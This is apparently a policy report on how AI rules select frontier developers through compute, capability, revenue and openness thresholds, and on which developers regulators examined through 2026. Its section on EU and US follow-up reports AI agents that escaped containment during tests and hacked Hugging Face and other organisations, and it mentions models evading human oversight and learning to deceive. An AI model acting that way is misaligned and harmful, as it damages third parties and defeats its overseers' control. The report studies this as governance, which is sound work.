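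Some researchers conclude that regulators should attach only modest duties to a compute threshold. Crossing it should oblige a developer to notify the authorities and study its model, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators may also require a few precautions at the threshold, such as protecting the model from theft, if they let the developer drop any that prove unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

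This kind of filter saves money for developers as well as regulators. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer, appeared shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that relied partly on compute. It argued that regulating systems by their actual risks instead would require someone to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. Many start-ups, unlike the largest companies, could not afford these tests, and most of the models tested would be ones that nobody had reason to worry about.

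Compute also roughly tracks what a developer can afford. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, using rental prices they admit are optimistic. These figures exclude staff, experiments and failed runs. As chips improve, these costs fall, and a threshold that once covered only rich companies begins to cover less wealthy ones.

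### Objections to compute thresholds

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A fixed threshold therefore misses some models that would have needed enough compute to cross it a few years earlier. Heim and Koessler reply that this happens gradually and that regulators can adjust the threshold, but they concede that the right direction isn't obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers can now reach a given capability with weaker hardware. Cheaper chips and a growing number of covered developers are reasons to raise it, as is evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless.

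Compute is also a poor measure for comparing risk across different types of model. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none, though a specialised biology model could be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a much larger chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed this by setting a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither the EU's presumption of systemic risk nor California's definition of a frontier model includes a lower threshold for such models.

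A harder objection is that developers now use a larger share of compute after pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. When Heim and Koessler wrote, later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and they advised regulators not to count those stages. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Other developers soon copied the approach. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, reports that industry observers put these later stages at 10 to 20 percent of training compute by mid-2025 and expected the share to rise.

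Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later stages. Epoch AI uses this to explain how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute.

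Lawmakers can meet part of this objection by counting compute from later training stages, as the EU and California do. New York does too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But the total can still be small. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or less than about 6.3×10^25 FLOP. By these estimates, most of the best models of that period were above the EU's threshold and below California's.

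Epoch AI expected the gap to close. Developers had increased reinforcement learning quickly because it was a small part of the budget, and once it became a large part, further gains would again require much more compute. If so, the dip behind the objection is temporary. But the newest entry at the top of Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Either the largest training runs have grown little since then or companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell.

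The thresholds don't count the compute a model uses while answering questions. A reasoning model usually does better when it runs for longer, so two customers can get quite different capabilities from the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators count run-time compute too. That would be hard to do before release, because customers decide how much to use, and with an open-weight model the developer may never find out how much they used.

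Distillation raises a different problem, because the cost of a distilled model can defensibly be calculated in more than one way. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of DeepSeek, which used its R1 reasoning model to improve a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the models involved cost closer to $1 billion.

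Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators raise a model's compute total when its developer builds on an existing model. The increase would reflect how much compute the developer saved, but estimates of these savings are rough and vary with the technique. A regulator that adopted the proposal would catch more of the small but capable models, but would lose much of the simplicity that made compute an attractive measure.

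These techniques weaken Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds are hard to avoid because cutting compute makes a model less capable. That holds if the training method stays the same, but a developer that switches to distillation or longer reasoning can keep much of the capability and stay under the threshold. Since small models are cheaper to run, the developer may have good commercial reasons to switch anyway, so an official would struggle to tell avoidance from ordinary engineering.

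Companies seem more likely to avoid coverage by disputing definitions than by openly cheating. Transformer argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, when they would have a good chance of being caught. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must count a training run that crashed and restarted, an experimental stage that produced no improvement, or the compute a model uses if it keeps learning after release. Each question can have a clear legal answer, but states may give different ones, so a company could be covered in one state but not in another with the same nominal threshold.

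### Testing what models can do

Capability is closer than compute to what lawmakers worry about. A model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without help is direct evidence of a cyber risk, however much compute its developer used. Heim and Koessler accept that capability is the better proxy and object only to using it as the first filter.

The main difficulty is timing, because developers can run a full set of tests only on a model that is finished or well into training. By then they have made the decisions about security and training data that an early warning might have changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a model learning to deceive its developer, may arise during training, when the model's abilities are hardest to determine.

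Testing is also expensive to do well. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluators to fine-tune the model and apply other enhancements until they have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts have not yet agreed which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to support legal duties. They suggest building on the tests of the American and British government institutes and on the risk levels in companies' own safety frameworks.

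The developer of a closed model decides which version outside testers receive, for how long, and whether they can test it without its safeguards. It can also train the model in ways that lower its score on a particular benchmark but barely affect its useful abilities. Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to prefer compute, which is harder for a developer to adjust.

If a bad test result triggers regulation, a developer has a reason not to run the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive "quite perverse", because the public depends on the companies' own research to learn about new dangers. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the duty to test applies whatever the developer expects to find. This seems to me the best argument for using compute first and capability second, and it holds even if compute predicts danger rather badly.

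Lawmakers must also decide whether to compare a model with its rivals or with a fixed level of danger. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares it with its rivals. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. That lag counts in the developer's favour under a relative test, but it may not under a fixed one. If the leading models gave real help to a weapons builder eight months earlier, a model that has only now reached that level gives similar help. Relative capability is useful for finding new dangers but is a poor way to decide when an older one has stopped mattering.

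### Revenue, research spending and users

Appenzeller and Perault, writing on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argue for selecting developers by revenue. The firm invests in start-ups and stands to gain if they have fewer duties, and the two say openly that they want to protect what they call "Little Tech".

They argue that compute and cost no longer separate large companies from small ones. A start-up may spend most of its investors' money on training long before it has many customers. When one company pre-trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third combines it with something else, regulators cannot easily divide the cost among them. By their estimate, up to 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. Revenue avoids these problems because accountants already measure it, and a company with high revenue can pay lawyers and auditors.

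This is a good argument about who can bear the cost of regulation, but it has little to do with which models are dangerous. The authors say that a Texas proposal's threshold of $100 billion in revenue would still separate start-ups from large platforms. In 2025 that threshold would have left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among the most capable in the world.

A revenue threshold can miss a capable developer such as Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. According to CAISI (2026), its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, though it was behind the American frontier. The company's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of California's $500 million threshold for large frontier developers, yet by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and if this continues it will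 pass the threshold in 2028, so California's heavier duties could not apply before 2029. The EU's compute test would have picked out the company much earlier, because Epoch AI puts its GLM-4 model, from January 2024, at 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the revenue threshold is for. California's legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and Z.ai fit that description. But a company with low revenue can be worth tens of billions of dollars, and releasing a model for free keeps revenue low while letting more people use the model.

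Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to regulate whole companies, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think many of the risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, hire a saboteur, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. It might also own two models that are harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one can act on its own for long periods and the other knows about biological weapons. They compare developers with banks, whose products change constantly and can become unsafe overnight if the bank is badly run.

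Their illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The difference from a revenue test matters for safety because companies spend on research before they release a model and earn revenue afterwards. A start-up that raised $3 billion and spent half of it on research would be covered at once, even if it had no customers, whereas Appenzeller and Perault would not cover it until its product succeeded.

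A company could try to split its spending between several subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law that covers only companies with high spending will miss them. They think such a law would still be necessary for the companies at the frontier, but admit that they have no very good answer for other developers.

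Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of tests based on company size. They point out that DeepSeek produced an influential model as a small firm, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also small by some ordinary measures, such as head count. A test based on the whole business could also cover a huge retailer or bank that is only experimenting with AI. Their criticism applies more to head count and general revenue than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only spending on advanced AI. But that spending is harder to check than revenue, because listed companies don't always report it separately and private ones need not publish it.

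User numbers, another measure of market size, indicate a kind of risk that compute does not. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses use the same model, a single flaw or successful attack can disrupt all of them, even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute to find the most widely used models. But user numbers are known only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know them even then, because other people can run copies without telling anyone.

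### Open weights

Openness is the easiest criterion to verify, because anyone can see whether the weights are available for download. The developer alone decides whether to make a model open, and can decide on the day of release.

The argument for scrutinizing open models more closely is that their developers can do less when something goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, block a user or add a safeguard for everyone at once. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of these things to their copies. Users can also fine-tune their copies to remove safeguards or to make the model better at a dangerous task.

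Supporters of open release reply that it lets other people find problems. Government evaluations of Chinese models are good evidence for this. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not among the companies known to have testing agreements with CAISI, yet CAISI has evaluated models from all three. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics in the month of its release. It judged the model the most capable Chinese model at that time, though still behind the leading American ones. An evaluator of a closed model has to buy ordinary customer access or ask the developer for more.

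Public weights also help outsiders check other criteria. They show how many parameters a model has, which is one of the two inputs to the compute formula. They don't show the other input, the number of training tokens, so a developer can publish its weights and still leave its training compute uncertain. They also don't show how the developer protects its unreleased models or what it found in its own safety tests.

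Both arguments can be right because they are about different things. Inspection helps people learn how dangerous a model is, but an open release can't be reversed, which limits what they can do about the danger afterwards. Inspection is most useful before release, when the developer can still act on the findings, but open publication normally allows it only afterwards. A regulator could get both outside inspection and time to act on it by asking for outside tests before a powerful model's weights become public.

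The CAISI results suggest that the danger from open models is real but usually delayed. All three models were behind the American frontier when CAISI tested them. An open model that is eight months behind is unlikely to be the first to have a dangerous ability, so governments and companies have some time to study the ability in closed models and prepare. Once an open model catches up, however, the ability becomes permanently available to everyone.

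Openness alone is therefore a weak indicator of risk. A small open model with weak capabilities is harmless, but if a model is capable enough to be dangerous, open release is a reason to test it more beforehand. The EU applies a version of this logic by withdrawing its open-source exemption from models with systemic risk.

### Combining the criteria

Each criterion fails in a different way, so most experts recommend using several. The effect of combining them depends on whether a developer must meet all the criteria or just one.

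California's upper tier requires both high compute and high revenue. The compute test excludes a bank with a small AI project, which answers one of Bommasani and colleagues' objections to size thresholds, and the revenue test exempts the kind of start-up a16z worries about burdening. Few companies meet both criteria, which suits a state with few specialists. However, a developer avoids the heavier duties if it falls below either threshold. Z.ai's revenue would exempt it however much compute it used, and a rich company would be exempt if better training methods kept its models below 10^26 FLOP.

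A model can enter the EU's upper tier through high training compute or designation by the European Commission. Bommasani and colleagues favour this flexibility because no single numerical threshold suits every risk. Designation gives developers less reason to keep a model just below the compute threshold, but it requires officials who can evaluate models and defend their decisions, and it leaves developers less certain which tier their models will fall into. The additional criteria won't deter avoidance if the Commission hardly ever designates a model.

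Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination, in which a company that trained one model above a compute threshold would take on duties that apply to the whole company. This would cover a small reasoning model like OpenAI's o1-mini, which was very capable for its size and almost certainly far below 10^26 FLOP, if its developer had also trained a model above the threshold. A rival that trained only small models would still be outside the law, even if its models were just as good.

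Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select models, then testing the capabilities of those selected. This concentrates expensive testing on the models where it is most likely to find risks, but nobody is obliged to test a model that never reaches the compute threshold. A dangerous small model may therefore come to light only if a user, journalist or evaluator happens to notice it. Government testing of popular open-weight models fills part of this gap, because CAISI and similar bodies can choose models by performance, regardless of compute.

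Every added criterion also needs updating. Compute thresholds need revision as training methods change, revenue thresholds as the industry grows, and capability tests as models become too capable for them. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace a measure entirely, as well as change its threshold. That power would let regulators keep up with the technology, but it would make it harder for developers to know years in advance which of their models the law will cover.

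## Which developers regulators have examined since 2023, and why

Officials rarely explain why they questioned one covered developer but not another, so the best evidence of how they choose is the record of whom they have examined. Several possible reasons often apply to the same company, and a regulator's stated reason may not be the only one.

### The European Commission's first requests

The AI Office used its enforcement powers within a month of gaining them in August 2026. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal compliance talks with the AI Office, and covered how they complied with copyright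 rules and what data they had used for training.

These requests are legally binding. Each must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches of the rules.

The Commission sent at least some of the requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late. It may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the post and reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. Virkkunen later said the requests were sent in August but did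 not give the day, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

Accounts also differ on the number of recipients. Mondaq says the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Those add up to roughly 30, so "more than 30" is probably the total for both sets of requests.

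The Commission seems to have chosen the first group by capability. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) links the requests to that summer's incidents, in which AI models hacked outside organisations during tests. The incidents may explain the timing but not the choice of about 10 companies, because most known cases involved only a few developers. Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) had also reported, before enforcement began, that the AI Office would probably start with safety problems common to all providers.

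The Commission chose the second group for failing to publish, which outsiders can check. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries on 7 August and concluded that another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its count left out models whose developers have until 2027 to comply.

Selection for the second group depended on whether a summary existed, and apparently not on its quality. A company could have stayed off the list by publishing a poor summary or by talking to the AI Office informally. This gives developers a strong reason to publish a summary but a much weaker one to make it useful.

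### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, also called it an investigation.

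Commission officials have consistently described the step as a request for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Virkkunen as saying in Dublin that the AI Office had "sent Requests for Information". In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

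Formal proceedings are a separate step, governed by a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces. The regulation also covers a company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the Commission plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

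The October reports also seem to combine two rounds of questions. Virkkunen's Dublin speech listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as the August safety requests. In Lisbon the following month, she said that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, Diário de Notícias reported. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission contacted the companies about the incidents in October. It may have approached them informally first, but Virkkunen's date is more precise and on the record.

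According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the November questions required the companies to describe every case in which a model breached containment and say whether it affected the EU. The companies also had to explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices. The Act's scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

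The panel can also prompt an examination itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel's members can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to use its enforcement powers. The Commission's account of the November questions mentions the panel's contribution but no alert.

Incidents alone don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic received the follow-up. Virkkunen's speech to the panel on 9 October also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico. Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had declined to sign the Code of Practice, which should have made questions more likely. The Commission may have considered the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic more serious, or it may have questioned Google and Meta without announcing it. Signing the Code did not spare OpenAI and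 Anthropic from detailed questions after their incidents.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A regulator that relies on such reports will tend to examine developers that detect and disclose their own failures, or whose victims detect and disclose them.

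### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission has no power over the incidents, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company whose agent escaped had put it into service (interview reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Küsters similarly concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

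A Commission official said the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. That comparison explains why a regulator would want jurisdiction, but Article 2(8) makes no exception for escapes. Its exemption for testing lasts until the company releases the model or puts it into service, and an escape is not ordinarily understood as either.

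The Commission has two better arguments. The first, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The second is that a company already selling models with systemic risk in the EU must assess and reduce their risks, and it has this duty whatever it is testing. It is still disputed whether the duty covers risks from an unreleased model.

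The other argument concerns the two models that powered the agent that carried out the OpenAI attack. Public reports describe one as unreleased and name the other as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that OpenAI had already released Sol. If Sol was on the EU market at the time of the attack, the exemption for activity before a model's release would not obviously cover Sol's part in the attack.

Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply once a company deploys a system internally, because the exemption covers only work done before any deployment. On this reading, the Act would cover an agent that staff use every day to write code, but not one used only in an experiment. This reading would bring many unreleased models under the Act, but it wouldn't settle the dispute over the July tests.

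If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have the least power to examine a company's most dangerous experiments, and a company that reports them does so largely by choice.

### State attorneys general and the FTC

US regulators' first public formal response to the Hugging Face attack came from states without frontier AI laws. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The signatories included Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, but not California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws.

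In the letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, covering the attack, earlier intrusions by its models, internal reviews, and concerns anyone had raised about its testing. They warned that courts could impose sanctions if relevant material disappeared before a lawsuit, but did not ask OpenAI to hand anything over. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

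They went further by asking OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed it could run them safely. Developers use such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so stopping them would have made one of the main risks harder to measure. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring better containment while letting the tests continue.

The letter also shows how a public disclosure can be used against the company that made it. The attorneys general quote OpenAI's published description of the tests in their demand to stop them, and use phrases from the same account in several categories of evidence. A vaguer account would have given them less to quote. But Hugging Face had found the intrusion first and reported it to the FBI, so OpenAI could not have avoided attention by saying nothing.

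The letter was an early step. It announced that the states would protect their residents but contained no finding and set no fine. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that several US states, which she did not name, were investigating.

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for documents about privacy, data security and false statements ChatGPT made about people. The public learned of the demand from a leak, and the FTC brought no public case from it in the next two years.

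On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers, how they enforced age limits and how they made money from engagement. The orders followed lawsuits by parents who said chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides.

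The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so receiving one did not mean that the FTC suspected a company of breaking the law. Such studies usually end in a report, although the FTC can use what it learns to open a case. It chose companies based on their products and who used them. It included Snap because teenagers use the chatbot in its app, and left out Anthropic even though Anthropic's models were among the most capable.

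The FTC's interest changed after the incidents of 2026. In September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to news reports listed by Bot Mutiny. Axios then reported that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for evidence) about safety incidents.

### Data protection and Grok

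Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, examined AI developers well before the EU's AI Act applied. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante cited press reports and tests in which the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children, and found the company did not check users' ages. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and opened another inquiry into how the company trained its model.

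The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, began examining ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after publishing more information about its use of data and adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

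This case is fairly direct evidence that an examination can change what a developer discloses. The Garante listed what OpenAI had to explain, and OpenAI published the explanations within weeks because it could not otherwise resume service in Italy. However, the new information was about privacy, and a data protection authority had no obvious power to demand the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

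DeepSeek drew attention in January 2025 when its chatbot suddenly became popular. Consumer groups complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, which asked what personal data the company collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its questions, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

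DeepSeek's origin raised concerns about data transfers to China, but its reply to the Italian regulator contributed at least as much to the order against it. OpenAI had negotiated with the same regulator two years earlier and was operating in Italy again within a month. The cases suggest that the severity of a regulator's action depends partly on how a company responds, which gives developers a reason to prepare good answers in advance.

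One of the clearest triggers for regulatory inquiries came in early January 2026, when users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people, including children, and many of the images appeared on the social network X. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's Attorney General began examining xAI two days later. The UK and Irish data protection authorities opened inquiries into Grok in February.

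The European Commission opened its own formal investigation into X in January under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It could use that law because X has enough users to count as a very large online platform. X restricted image editing within weeks of the first reports, before any regulator had reached a decision. EU legislators then banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, effective 2 December 2026.

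### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI can test unreleased models only if the developer agrees, and in May 2026 the European Commission was still in a similar position. It had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but had no access to it. Only the UK institute had been able to test Mythos directly. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had formally requested access. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked.

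The debate over AI and hacking had started with Mythos, but OpenAI was the company offering access, so a list of the models that the Commission could examine that month would have been misleading. By offering access, a developer can also appear cooperative, choose which model officials see first and influence what they learn to look for.

Agence Europe reports that Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also quotes Virkkunen as saying that from August, developers would have to answer the Commission's requests for information and give it any access it needed. Even then, Christoph explains, the Commission may evaluate a model only if the information it has requested is insufficient or the scientific panel issues an alert.

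Developers' consent may also matter in practice because the AI Office has few staff, and testing a model is easier for a small office when the developer supplies tools, computing and staff who can answer questions. About 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

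### Cases sorted by trigger

The table groups the main cases by the trigger that best explains them, though several had more than one.

| Main trigger | Examination | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | Commission assessing the replies; formal proceedings reportedly planned |
| Incident | 15 state attorneys general, OpenAI, August 2026 | Demands to preserve evidence and stop some tests |
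| Incident | FTC, OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Compulsory demands for evidence |
| Incident and privacy | Garante, OpenAI, 2023 | Service suspended for four weeks; €15 million fine, which OpenAI appealed |
| Complaint and foreign origin | Garante, DeepSeek, 2025 | Order to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Failure to publish | European Commission, about 20 companies, August 2026 | Formal requests on copyright and training data |
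| Harm to children | Garante, Luka (Replika), 2023 | Order to stop processing data; €5 million fine |
| Harm to children | FTC, seven companies, September 2025 | Study of companion chatbots |
| Sexualised images, including of children | Several regulators, X and xAI, 2026 | Investigations opened; X restricted image editing |
| Capability | European Commission, about 10 developers, August 2026 | Companies replied; Commission assessing the answers |

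Most of the cases against named companies concern incidents or harm to children. In both kinds of case, officials can identify a victim and a date, and can often act under existing consumer or privacy law. Officials have also asked questions about models' ability to cause harm in future, but in these cases they have not yet penalized a company for it.

It is harder to tell whether a complaint prompted scrutiny, because people often complain about matters already in the news. The consumer groups filed their complaint against DeepSeek during a week of intense press coverage. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The AI Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a formal right to complain to the AI Office. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead to a request for information.

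It isn't clear that any regulator acted because of the number of users alone. That number made X subject to the Digital Services Act and helped bring ChatGPT and DeepSeek to the Garante's attention. But the Garante acted against Replika before ChatGPT, even though Replika had far fewer users. A large audience makes harm more likely to occur and to be noticed, so the effect of audience size is hard to separate from the effect of an incident.

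Foreign origin is also hard to establish as a reason for scrutiny. DeepSeek's case involved data transfers to China, but the Commission's August requests went to both American and Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Most leading developers are American, so almost any selection by capability will produce a mostly American list. President Trump has accused the EU of targeting American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions. This might make the Commission slower to act, or more careful to question companies from several countries at once.

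A few examinations had nothing to do with safety. In 2024 the European Commission asked Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok about competition in AI, then sent further questions about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, as Cheddar reported. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A count of all inquiries into OpenAI would include this one, but it is little evidence of how regulators choose whom to question about dangerous models.

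### Gaps in the record

Regulators deliberately keep most examinations out of the public record, and informal compliance talks are even less visible. When the Commission confirmed its August requests, it named no recipients. Virkkunen later named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The nearly 30 other recipients may have received equally demanding questions.

The FTC's demands usually become public when the agency announces them, a company discloses them or somebody leaks them. Leaks are more likely for companies that journalists already follow, so a small developer could receive and answer the same demand without appearing in the news.

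Press attention can influence which developers regulators examine, as well as which examinations become publicly known. The Commission learned of some escapes by reading about them, and the Garante cited press reports when it acted against Replika. Regulators may therefore examine well-known companies more often, and the public also hears about those examinations more often. The known cases are not enough to measure either effect.

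The members of the scientific panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. If developers with the weakest monitoring also miss the most incidents, some of the companies that most need examination will appear in neither the Commission's files nor the news.

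## Whether frontier developers face more oversight than others

Frontier developers have more legal duties than smaller developers of general-purpose models, and most of the known inquiries into AI developers involve them. Makers of AI medical devices face stricter checks than either group, because a regulator usually reviews their products before sale. However, small companies have lost most of the cases over deceptive AI claims, and no frontier developer has yet paid a fine under a law written for frontier AI.

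### Legal duties

CSIS groups the AI Act's requirements into two duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and four more for providers of the most capable models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) counts six main obligations in SB 53. By these counts, a large frontier developer has 12 duties, while a company whose biggest model took 10^24 FLOP to train has two. The totals are rough because CSIS combines some duties that the Act lists separately, and one document can often satisfy both the EU and California.

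Duties for specialised products depend on how people use the system, regardless of its training compute. The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, along with many medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, clear instructions, human oversight, and accuracy and security. EU legislators have postponed these duties, but New York City already bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

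Medical devices have the strictest rules. In the United States, a company generally cannot sell software that diagnoses disease from scans until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved it. In the most common procedure, the company must show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and the FDA can demand more evidence before deciding. After the product goes on sale, the company must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days, and let inspectors see its records. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires frontier developers to get approval before releasing a model.

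The FDA decides whether to review a product based on its intended use. A start-up that sells software for reading X-rays needs clearance even if it built the software on someone else's model. The developer of that model does not need clearance to offer a chatbot that answers medical questions, as long as it does not market the chatbot as a diagnostic device.

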